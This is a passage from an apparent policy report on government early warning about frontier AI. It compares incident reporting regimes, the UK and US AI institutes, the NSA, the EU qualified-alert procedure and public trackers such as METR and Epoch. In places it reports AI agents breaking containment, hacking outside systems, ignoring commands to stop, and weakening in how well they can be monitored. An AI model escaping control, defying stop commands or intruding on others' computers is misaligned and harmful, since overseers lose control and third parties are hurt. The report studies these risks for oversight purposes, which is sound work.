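The other case is more encouraging. In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers found them in recent months while testing unreleased models and "promptly reported" them to the US government. The weaknesses do not affect the government's standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

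The warning gave people time to act. In June, Trump had given federal agencies until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum methods, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). On 2 December, after the disclosures, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move immediately. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

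No incident-reporting law would have produced this result, because the companies had discovered a new fact about mathematics and there was no incident to report. Some of the most important warnings about AI may come from such discoveries, so a list of reportable events should include discoveries as well as accidents.

Outsiders cannot tell how well the channel worked. The companies are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, which is reasonable if the dates would help an attacker guess the method, but nobody else can then check whether they reported "promptly". A government office would know when the reports arrived, but it would also need the companies' records to learn how long they had waited.

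The government also relied on the companies to help judge the danger. In a joint statement with two other agencies, the NSA concluded, "in consultation with these technology companies", that there was no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA employs many mathematicians who can check such a claim themselves. The government would be much more dependent on a company that reported, for example, that its model had hidden aims but was safely under control.

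Companies may not always be this open. These companies had strong reasons to come forward. The weak cryptography protects their own systems too, each might have worried that someone else would find the same flaws, and reporting them reflected well on the companies. None of these reasons applies when a company finds that its best-selling product deceives customers.

Governments outside the United States may depend on the US government to pass on what it knows, because the companies describe reporting only to it. British officials did confirm that they knew of an undisclosed discovery, according to a news report quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, but it is unclear whether any foreign government will count as a trusted partner under the August framework, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted.

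### The incentive not to look

Supporters of voluntary reporting argue that it brings in more information, and sooner. Engineers can phone about a problem they only half understand, whereas company lawyers review every sentence of a legally required report. Both autumn disclosures support this view, because the companies reported things that no law appears to have required.

A voluntary system yields the least information from the companies with the most to hide. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, responded to the cryptography disclosures by reminding companies of their commitments in the White House Accord. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the Accord in September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, but because it is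 voluntary, the government has little hold over a signatory that changes its mind and none over a company that never signed.

Cooperating can also hurt a developer. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, and suggests that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' willingness to comply. A developer that saw this happen may decide to cooperate early to stay on good terms with officials, or may just as easily decide not to show them its most impressive results.

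Requiring companies to report incidents does not remove this incentive and can strengthen it. A company that searches its records must report the incidents it finds, while a rival that never searches can truthfully say it has discovered none. Suppose that disclosing an incident costs a company $10 million in lost business, while an outsider's discovery of the same incident would cost it $100 million. Financially, the company does better by not searching unless the chance of exposure is above 10%. The chance is probably far lower when a tip is sitting in a police spam folder.

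A government can change any of the three numbers. Confidentiality reduces what a developer loses by disclosing. SB 53 already exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymized summaries. But customers and outside researchers then learn less, and a collection of secret reports about dangerous models is a target for spies. The Congressional Research Service also raises the risk of spying about the federal framework.

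SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is too small to matter much to a company with billions in revenue. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which any board should take seriously.

The third option is to make exposure more likely by requiring companies to keep records and search them. This is affordable. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts to find its four break-ins. If we assume an AI system could screen a transcript for a twentieth of a cent, that search would cost about $240,000. Human review would probably cost more. If one transcript in every 100,000 raised a false alarm, investigators would have about 4,800 cases to read. A small company has fewer transcripts, so its costs would be lower. Each company should report how many records it searched along with what it found,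 because a company that finds more by searching more thoroughly could otherwise look more dangerous than the rest.

Aviation uses both mandatory and confidential reporting. American operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately of an accident. Pilots can report lesser mistakes to a confidential system, and if they do so within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation. NASA runs the system because pilots did not trust the FAA with their reports.

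An AI version could require reports within 72 hours of a short list of serious events: the theft of a leading model's weights, a system that its operators cannot stop, or an AI agent's intrusion into someone else's computers. Companies could report lesser incidents and worrying discoveries through a confidential channel, with no penalty if they did so promptly. This protection should not cover a company that failed to search its records, or one that knew about a problem and let it continue. The comparison with aviation is imperfect, because pilots report on themselves as individuals, while an AI company may have billions of dollars at stake. But the two-part arrangement would have covered both the false tip and the cryptographic weaknesses, which current laws do not.

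Someone would still have to put the reports together. Today, California and the EU could each receive an incident report about the same model, the NSA and the Commerce Department could each have test results for it, and an intelligence report could describe a foreign attempt to steal it. California may pass its reports to the federal government but does not have to, and the federal framework is secret. A watch office would need written agreements with each of these bodies before an emergency, including permission to combine a company's confidential reports with classified intelligence.

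## How close government AI institutes come to being warning units

Several governments already have bodies that test frontier models or question the companies that build them. None has all six features of a warning unit: a mandate to warn, a continuous watch, indicators set in advance, access to non-public information, regular products and a direct line to a decision-maker. Most have good information but no one assigned to combine it with what other people know.

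### Testing and watching

Evaluators test whether one model can do something specific, such as break into a simulated company network, whereas analysts on a watch interpret what several developments mean together.

In the spring of 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model called V4 Pro. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that the model was about eight months behind the best American models overall. AISI, the British institute, looked only at cyber skills and found that V4 Pro and another open model, GLM-5.2, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. That gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

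Both results can be right, since they measure different abilities, but a health minister can't decide what to do from them alone. If hospitals need a year to replace their old software, both gaps are too short, and the work must start before any closed model shows a dangerous ability. The police might also know whether criminals are using the new models, which would help the minister decide.

A test can show how much a model would help a novice build a weapon, but it can't show whether any novice is trying to build one. The head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, spoke in October 2026 about rogue actors' interest in using AI for biological weapons. A watch office would review that kind of intelligence together with the test results.

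Tests also depend on someone having thought of the question. The most important finding from OpenAI's hacking evaluation was that agents built a message board, which nobody had designed the evaluation to look for.

### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI is a research organisation inside Britain's science ministry. AISI says it has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and access to leading models before release. Some companies also let it see how they develop their models.

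Companies give this access voluntarily. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share models, and write that its early access has been under threat. In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about safety. The committee found ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting.

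AISI's best-known product is its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which first appeared in December 2025 and drew on two years of tests. Models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks had risen from about 10% in early 2024 to 50%. In simplified tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself, the success rate rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. But AISI's experts also needed 40 times as much effort to get round one model's safeguards as they had for another model released six months earlier.

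Because AISI asked successive models similar questions, these figures show how fast models are changing. They are less useful for deciding when to act, since the 60% figure comes with no threshold at which a minister should do so. The UK government's factsheet on the report, *AI Security Institute* (2025), describes the report as a shared evidence base for government, industry and researchers, which is a reasonable aim for a scientific publication but is different from warning.

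AISI has since moved closer to using indicators. In May 2026 it set out how people might lose the ability to monitor AI agents, then tracked the relevant properties in its tests of unreleased models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported in December that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. AISI could make that comparison only because it had recorded its expectations beforehand.

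AISI doesn't seem to have a continuous watch, and in the incident it reported in August, its own agents misbehaved for days before anyone noticed. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, partly fills this gap. According to the factsheet, the NCSC works closely with AISI to monitor developments and address cyber threats. It also routinely warns British organisations about attacks, and in May 2025 it published an assessment of how AI would change the cyber threat by 2027. Together, the two bodies give Britain something close to a warning function for cyberattacks that use AI. AISI doesn't appear to have a comparable partner for loss of control.

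AISI can reach the prime minister directly. Its website lists its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, as the prime minister's AI adviser. Its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November 2026 (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports AISI's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that nations must agree that humans should always retain control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

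The letter meets Grabo's condition that the policymaker must know he has been warned. But Burnham had already set out his plans for AI at the United Nations in September, and his office published the letter on the afternoon he spoke to the MPs. The letter may have done more to support a policy he had already chosen than to change his mind.

### The US center

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute and by October 2026 had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has voluntary agreements with the frontier developers and a mandate to lead evaluations of abilities that matter for national security, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, an organisation that places technical experts in government.

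Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro is a good example of careful testing. The center ran nine benchmarks covering cyber skills, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two of them were not public, so DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained its model on the answers. The center then combined the scores with a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ:

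P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

On the center's published scale, a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it, and an extra 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro means its odds of solving a given task are about 12 times as high. If DeepSeek's model had a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

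DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks had suggested a lag of only about two months. On the center's private software test, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The center chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, which reduces the risk that an American agency picked tests to show America well ahead. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. However, outsiders still can't repeat the private tests.

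The center's cost figures might interest a watch office as much as the lag, because cheaper models tend to spread faster. In an earlier evaluation, CAISI had found that DeepSeek's models were behind American ones on both cost and performance, but V4 Pro was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. The center could only test a model that anyone could already download, so its results provide little evidence of what DeepSeek was developing next.

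In October, the company Scale AI released a chemistry benchmark it had developed with the center. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 realistic questions whose answers could serve good or harmful purposes. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on them. The typical model answered about half correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. Even when a model identified a question as possibly dangerous, it usually answered.

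The center has become a less dependable source of warnings. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee advanced a bill in June to write the center into law.

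Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report that the administration planned to move three senior staff there. These changes may bring the center closer to people who can act, but critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. The lack of the dull reports that Grabo valued is already a problem for warning, because outsiders can't tell a quiet month from one in which somebody suppressed an alarm.

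### The National Security Agency

Unlike the civilian institutes, the NSA intercepts foreign communications, runs a 24-hour operations center, and has a director who is also responsible for the security of classified and military networks. Horizon reports that the NSA's AI Security Center works with CAISSI on evaluations. The center is also responsible for the company partnerships that the president ordered in June, which could include help with vetting staff.

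The NSA's December advice on post-quantum cryptography, which followed the AI companies' discoveries, shows that the agency can turn a laboratory result into a warning for network operators, though in a field where it has worked for decades. The AI Security Center's publicly stated tasks mainly concern protecting technology from theft and attack, and do not include warning of loss of control or automated AI research. The government's classified benchmark is similarly narrow, focusing on cyber skills.

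OpenAI and others have argued that a civilian agency should do the evaluations. Secrecy is a good reason to agree, at least when the audience is wide, because hospital managers and most foreign governments can't act on a classified score. But a civilian agency would know less about foreign spies, so the NSA would still need to contribute.

### Europe's qualified alert

The EU is the only one of these jurisdictions with a formal AI alert in its law. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and a scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises it. The European Commission's *Article 90*, the text of the relevant provision, lets the panel send the AI Office a "qualified alert". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure:

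1. The panel has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" across the EU, or that it meets the law's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The law presumes that a model meets them if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations.
2. Panel members write an alert that gives the facts, their reasons and a contact at the company. They may include information they have gathered themselves.
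3. More than half of all the members must approve it, which means 31 votes if the panel has 60 members.
4. The panel sends the alert to the AI Office through a secure interface. It can correct or withdraw the alert later.
5. The AI Office has two weeks to process the alert. If it asks for more information, the two weeks do not start until it has the answer.
6. The AI Office either closes the alert or, after informing a board of national representatives, uses its legal powers. It can demand documents, evaluate the model or ask the company to take measures such as restricting or withdrawing it.
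7. If the AI Office acts, three panel members advise the Commission on the measures.

An alert can also lead the Commission to designate a model as having systemic risk, which gives its developer extra duties (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026).

The procedure has several strengths. The panel needs only a reasonable suspicion to issue an alert, and the AI Office must respond to every alert. The Commission must also publish the experts' declarations of interest, and the experts may not work for AI developers.

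The procedure is slow, though, if the panel wants to see a company's documents before it votes. At least a third of the members must authorise the request, the AI Office has two weeks to consider it, and the company then needs time to reply. After the vote, the AI Office has another two weeks to review the alert. The two reviews alone could take a month, so the panel would do better to send an urgent alert on the evidence it has. The panel's rules can also include a "silence procedure", under which a proposal normally passes unless members object by a deadline.

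The experts have little financial incentive to look for danger. The regulation lets any of them begin preparing an alert but provides payment only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so an expert who notices something worrying may have to investigate it unpaid.

A bigger limitation is that an alert concerns a particular model and its provider. Alerts therefore suit a dangerous product better than a pattern across several companies, such as agents from different developers learning to cooperate. They don't suit a secret foreign project at all if nobody can name the model. They may not even cover every dangerous model within Europe's reach. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the Act applies to models that escape from a company's tests.

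The panel does not appear to have used its power by late November 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, describes the panel's work since a special meeting on 9 October and mentions no qualified alert. An alert could still have gone unpublished, because the regulation does not explicitly list alerts among the documents the Commission must publish. The Commission appointed the experts only in June, and the panel first met in person on 23 November.

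By then it had contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. The companies had to answer about every case in which a model had broken containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed since. This was closer to keeping watch than a formal alert would have been, because collecting all the cases from both companies is how an office finds a pattern. But the requests came late, months after the main incidents had become public, and the Commission does not mention putting the questions to Meta, which had reported similar break-ins.

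### Other countries

Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have institutes like AISI, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. The institutes' international network has worked mainly on shared methods and joint tests, including a 2025 test of AI agents in several languages. Late that year, the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. A channel for urgent warnings could help the smaller members more than another joint test, because few of them can expect early access to the leading models.

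The main bodies compare as follows:

| Feature | UK AISI | US CAISSI | NSA and its AI Security Center | EU AI Office and panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate to warn | Partly: it informs governments about emerging risks | No: it tests models and develops standards | Partly: for threats to sensitive networks | Partly: the panel may send alerts but has no duty to |
| Continuous watch | No sign of one | No sign of one | Yes for intelligence generally, unclear for AI | No sign of one |
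| Indicators set in advance | Partly: repeated tests and tracking of monitorability | Partly: repeated benchmarks | Partly: a classified cyber benchmark | Partly: a threshold for training computation |
| Non-public information | Yes, from willing companies | Yes, from willing companies | Yes, from willing companies and foreign intelligence | Yes, and it can compel companies to answer |
| Regular products | Partly: the *Trends Report* and research papers | No: it has stopped publishing | Advisories, but no known regular AI warning | No regular warning |
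| Direct line to a decision-maker | Yes, to the prime minister | Yes, but informal | Yes | Yes, within the Commission |

### Should the institutes have a duty to warn?

The best reason to leave AISI and CAISI as scientific bodies is that they depend on companies' trust. A developer might show testers less if it expected every worrying result to reach a minister as an alarm. AISI is careful to keep that trust. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it offers developers its expertise and states that it is not seeking to mandate requirements. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow louder.

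A duty to warn could also damage the science. An institute that has publicly predicted a danger has some interest in finding it in the next test. Its staff might fear being blamed for any disaster they had not warned about, and so warn about everything. Ministers might press for a more frightening assessment to support a tougher law, or a calmer one to attract investment.

These are serious objections to turning an institute into a watch office, but they are weaker against a duty to pass on important results. AISI named the models of two leading developers in its August incident report, and in December its researchers were still describing tests of unreleased models. This one case suggests that companies tolerate some candour, though it doesn't prove that they always will. AISI's scientists are also among the few people in government who can explain why a result is alarming.

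The American center's experience undermines the argument that having no duty to report keeps an institute independent. The center had no such duty, but this did not protect it from politics, and it could stop publishing without breaking any rule. Stopping would have been harder if a law had required it to send its results to Congress every quarter. A fixed duty would help AISI too. If its directors had to write whenever a result passed an agreed threshold, nobody could suspect them of timing a letter to suit the prime minister.

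The best arrangement is probably a narrow duty for an institute to tell a named official, in writing and within two days, when a test crosses a threshold or produces something its scientists did not expect. The scientists would explain the result and how sure they were of it. The official would compare it with intelligence, company reports and other countries' tests before deciding whether to issue a warning. Companies would know the thresholds beforehand, which would help preserve their trust but would also show them which results to avoid. The duty to report unexpected results would therefore matter most, though it would also be the hardest to enforce.

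## Public observatories, incident databases and trackers

The official who compares test results with intelligence can also use evidence that no government controls. Nonprofits, universities and international organisations log AI incidents, measure what models can do, estimate how many chips companies own and summarise the research, and most of this work is free. Few of these bodies aim to warn anyone, though, so a watch office needs to know how they produce a figure before relying on it.

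### Incident collections

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. It defines an incident as an event in which an AI system leads to harm, such as an injury or a breach of someone's rights, and a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an automatic sorting process. A commercial service groups more than 150,000 news articles a day into events, of which about 1,000 involve AI. One language model discards the events that look irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest. The software then labels each article separately, and the event takes the majority label. The process runs daily on events one to four days old.

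That makes it the fastest public tracker, but also a rough one. The OECD does not verify the stories, and its description gives the average output as about 10 entries a day in one place and 30 in another. The OECD changed its method in November 2024, so a jump in entries around that date may only reflect the new software. The monitor is likely to record articles that appear after the four days as a separate event, so it might count the Hugging Face intrusion, which produced fresh news for weeks, several times.

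Members of the public and specialists submit reports to the AI Incident Database, and editors group them into numbered incidents. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents that the database added between May and July 2026. Some were new, but one was a wrongful arrest from 2021. Another entry, relevant to anyone watching for loss of control, describes an AI agent that reportedly tried to delete a Meta researcher's emails despite commands to stop. That incident happened in February, so it took more than two months to appear in the database.

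The editors' choices also affect the totals. Atherton noticed reports of fake videos around Kosovo's election and searched back through the local press, and at least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. The previous roundup had 109 entries, and an official would be wrong to read the increase as a 36% rise in harm in one quarter. Removing the Kosovo entries wouldn't make the two quarters comparable, because Atherton had been searching the Balkan press in the earlier quarter too.

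Several better-known publications reuse this database. Stanford University's annual AI Index reported 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) charts the Index's figures and notes that the database keeps revising its counts for past years. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* describes how a language model grades the same entries for severity. An official who saw all of these might mistake them for independent sources that agree. The MIT grades are still useful for finding the few serious cases quickly.

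Neither collection would have discovered the incidents of summer 2026. The public learned of them only from independent researchers, AI companies, companies that had been attacked and government evaluators, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour, according to an Axios report that Parekh (2026) discussed in *AI*. By then, incident numbers in the AI Incident Database had reached about 1,700, covering every kind of AI harm over many years. The two figures are not directly comparable, because an episode in a company's records may be trivial, but the public collections clearly hold only a small part of the evidence.

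### When attention raises the count

Suppose AI systems cause 10,000 harmful events every month, and newspapers cover three in every thousand. A monitor that relies on newspaper reports will record 30. If a dramatic incident then draws more attention to AI and newspapers start covering six in every thousand, the monitor will record 60, although AI is causing no more harm than before.

Something like this may have happened to the OECD's figures. By July 2026 the monitor held about 16,358 entries, and the OECD observed that incidents seemed to be getting more media attention but had fallen as a share of all AI news. Dividing by all AI news helps, but it can mislead in the other direction, because a month full of stories about AI companies' stock prices would lower the share even if harm was increasing.

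Warnings can add to the monitor's count. One of its entries for July 2026 is a public warning by economists and technology leaders about job losses. If a government's watch office issued an alarming bulletin and newspapers covered it, the monitor might record a new hazard, and the office might then cite the rising count in its next bulletin.

An office should therefore use these collections to find individual cases to investigate. To measure a trend, it could count only events that journalists would have covered in any year, such as deaths or the closure of a hospital. These counts would be very small but less affected by changes in journalists' interest in AI.

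### METR's time horizons

METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face intrusion, publishes the best-known measure of AI progress, the 50% time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. It measures task difficulty, and the model usually finishes much faster than the expert.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, which mainly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI model six times on each task and fits the same kind of curve that the American testing center used for DeepSeek's model, with task length as the measure of difficulty:

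P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(log₂ H − log₂ t)))

Here *t* is the time a human needs for the task, *H* is the horizon and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For a model with a horizon of 40 hours and an illustrative β of 0.7, the chance of success is about 80% on a 10-hour task and 20% on a 160-hour one. These are averages over many tasks. GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks close to its horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest.

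*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure on 20 November. According to reporting relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

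A METR evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and METR skips some models. A longer delay arose because its tasks were too short. In May 2026 METR warned that it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and it did not release an update with much longer tasks until November. A government relying on this measure would have had trouble interpreting it for half a year, while the best models were improving quickly.

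The exact horizons are uncertain too. For the earlier set of about 230 tasks, METR (2026) estimated that the error was often a factor of two in either direction. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), found that accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28–47% but changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation. The doubling time changed more when METR changed its tasks in January. Its estimate for the period since 2023 fell by about a fifth, from 165 days to 131 (METR, 2026).

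Equal steps on METR's chart may also represent unequal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that AI models had little more trouble with 30-minute tasks than with 2-minute ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The UK's Government Office for Science cites a rise since March 2024 that started at 4 minutes, so the early part of that rise probably represents less progress than it appears to.

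The bias towards tidy tasks with checkable answers may be large. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolated METR horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their internal work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolations are 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' figures. The comparison is rough because it uses extrapolations instead of METR's own measurements and because the tasks differ, but METR also finds that models do worse on messier tasks. The gap is partly good news for a warning office. If tests run ahead of practical use by a factor of 33, and horizons double every 3.6 months, the office would see an ability in the tests about 18 months before companies could rely on it. Naam thinks the gap is growing, which would make the lead time longer.

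### A working month as an indicator

Negele and colleagues suggest that month-long tasks should trigger faster decisions in the EU. An office could use this measure to apply their suggestion by defining the indicator in advance as a METR 50% horizon above 167 hours, or one working month. That is just over two doublings from 40 hours, so at the current pace a public model would reach it around the middle of 2027. If the true horizon is half or twice the published one, the date moves by 3.6 months, to autumn or spring.

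That is a few months later than the February figures implied, though METR's change of tasks may explain some of the difference. The office can use the time to ask developers, in confidence, how their unreleased models perform on similar tasks. METR's chart covers public models, so an unreleased one may pass the threshold first.

The judgement tasks in the November update may be better evidence of whether AI is about to take over AI research than a long time horizon, which steady progress would also produce. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If METR's staff began using evaluations designed by a model, the change would look small, but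 it would be a better sign than a longer horizon that AI could choose its own research directions.

### Chips, computing and data centers

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates the physical resources behind AI. Its public databases cover AI models, chip sales, computing clusters and large data centers, and its staff add to them throughout the year. To study a data center, they combine satellite images with building permits and company statements. Cooling equipment is visible from above, so they can count the units, estimate how much heat the site produces, and from that estimate roughly how much power and computing capacity it has.

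When a company does not publish the computing used to train a model, Epoch may estimate it from the hardware:

training computation = chips × operations per second × share of capacity used × seconds

For example, 100,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% of capacity for 90 days, would perform about 3 × 10^26 operations, some 30 times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. At 20% of capacity, the total would be half that. Companies rarely publish any of these inputs, so the estimates for secretive developers may be wrong by a large factor.

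Epoch's data are also incomplete. In 2025, Epoch estimated that its list of more than 500 AI supercomputers covered only 10–20% of the world's total capacity. Sites whose owners publicise them are easier to find, so the data probably understate secret projects, including Chinese ones. Images that are a few weeks or months old do little harm because construction is slow. An office watching for a foreign breakthrough could compare Epoch's estimates with classified ones. A large difference would be worth investigating, whichever estimate was wrong.

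### Periodic syntheses

The International AI Safety Report is the most thorough summary of the evidence. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about 100 experts contribute. It reviews published research, and government representatives comment on drafts. The process is careful but slow. The team finished the first full edition in early December 2024, two weeks before OpenAI announced results from its o3 model that were far better than earlier ones, and Bengio had to add a note before publication in January 2025. Partly because a yearly report was too slow, the team published two shorter updates in October and November 2025. The second full edition appeared in February 2026.

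The United Nations created a second body, a scientific panel, in August 2025. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members the following February. The panel must write a yearly summary for a UN dialogue on AI governance. Its remit excludes military uses, so it is a poor source on foreign military projects, but it may be the one source that reaches governments with no AI institute. Stanford's AI Index comes out each spring and draws mostly on the previous year's data, so some of its figures are more than a year old by publication.

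A watch office can best use these reports to set its starting probabilities and to check whether its analysts have drifted away from what most scientists believe. It should not expect the reports to contain news. The check is limited because a report that many experts must agree on tends to leave out the weak or disputed early signs that warning depends on.

| Tracker | New material | Usual delay | Best use for a watch office |
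|---|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor | Daily | 1–4 days | Finding cases to investigate |
| AI Incident Database | Continuous, with quarterly roundups | Days to years | Details of past cases |
| METR's time horizons | Irregular | Weeks to months | A threshold set in advance |
| Epoch AI | Continuous | Weeks to months | A check on intelligence about computing |
| International AI Safety Report | Yearly, sometimes with updates | Months | Starting probabilities |
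| UN panel | Yearly | Months | Evidence that many governments share |
| AI Index | Yearly | 4–16 months | Long-run trends |

### What the trackers can and cannot replace

Of the six features of a warning unit, the main one these bodies have is regular products. The OECD's software comes closest to a continuous watch, but it covers only newspapers. METR's measure can serve as an indicator once someone else sets the threshold. METR also sees some non-public information, as it did during its six days at OpenAI. None of these bodies has a mandate to warn or a direct line to someone who must respond.

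The main advantage of public trackers is that outsiders can check their work. Fithian and ErnestScribbler could find weaknesses in METR's method because METR publishes its data and code, but nobody outside government can check the classified cyber benchmark in this way. Public trackers can also survive a change of government. The US government backed the first International AI Safety Report but not the second, which was published anyway, and METR kept publishing when the American testing center stopped.

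Independent researchers sometimes look for incidents where nobody else has. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that on 28 September 2026 the research lab Transluce told the Canadian government that AI agents had apparently tried and failed to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada in May and June. Transluce thought the tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents but did not confidently attribute the attempts to the company. It shared this information voluntarily, about four months after the first attempt.

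Independence is harder to maintain when the evidence belongs to companies. Newsroom America reported that in early November METR released a heavily redacted study suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Such a finding matters more to a warning office than almost anything in the public databases. Funding can also threaten independence. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that Epoch built, and Epoch did not disclose this until December 2024. The AI Incident Database has said that it needs sustaining funding as well as project grants, and has tried offering compliance organisations early access to its data in return for support.

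A government could buy the same kind of access. Several small contracts of about five years each would give the trackers some security and cost little compared with building rival databases. Under these contracts, each body should be free to publish whatever it finds, and should phone the watch office when a figure crosses an agreed threshold or a researcher sees something strange. Transluce's researchers could then have told an official with access to OpenAI's records about their discovery as soon as they suspected a connection.

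## Where to put the office and who should lead it

In the United States, a researcher with alarming evidence would have trouble knowing which part of the government to contact. Horizon's June 2026 guide to federal work on AI security covers eleven departments, agencies and groups of offices. By then the Treasury had become one of the most active, though it had done very little on AI policy six months earlier. Several authors have proposed giving one body the job of putting the evidence together, but they disagree about where it should sit and how much power it should have.

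### Four American proposals

The State Department commissioned the earliest plan from Gladstone AI, a consultancy. Harris, Harris and Beall (2024), in *Defense in Depth*, proposed an AI Observatory to keep the government's view of the field accurate and up to date. They also wanted an indications and warnings framework, scenario-based contingency plans, and eventually a regulator that could license AI development. They spent thirteen months on the plan and consulted more than 200 people.

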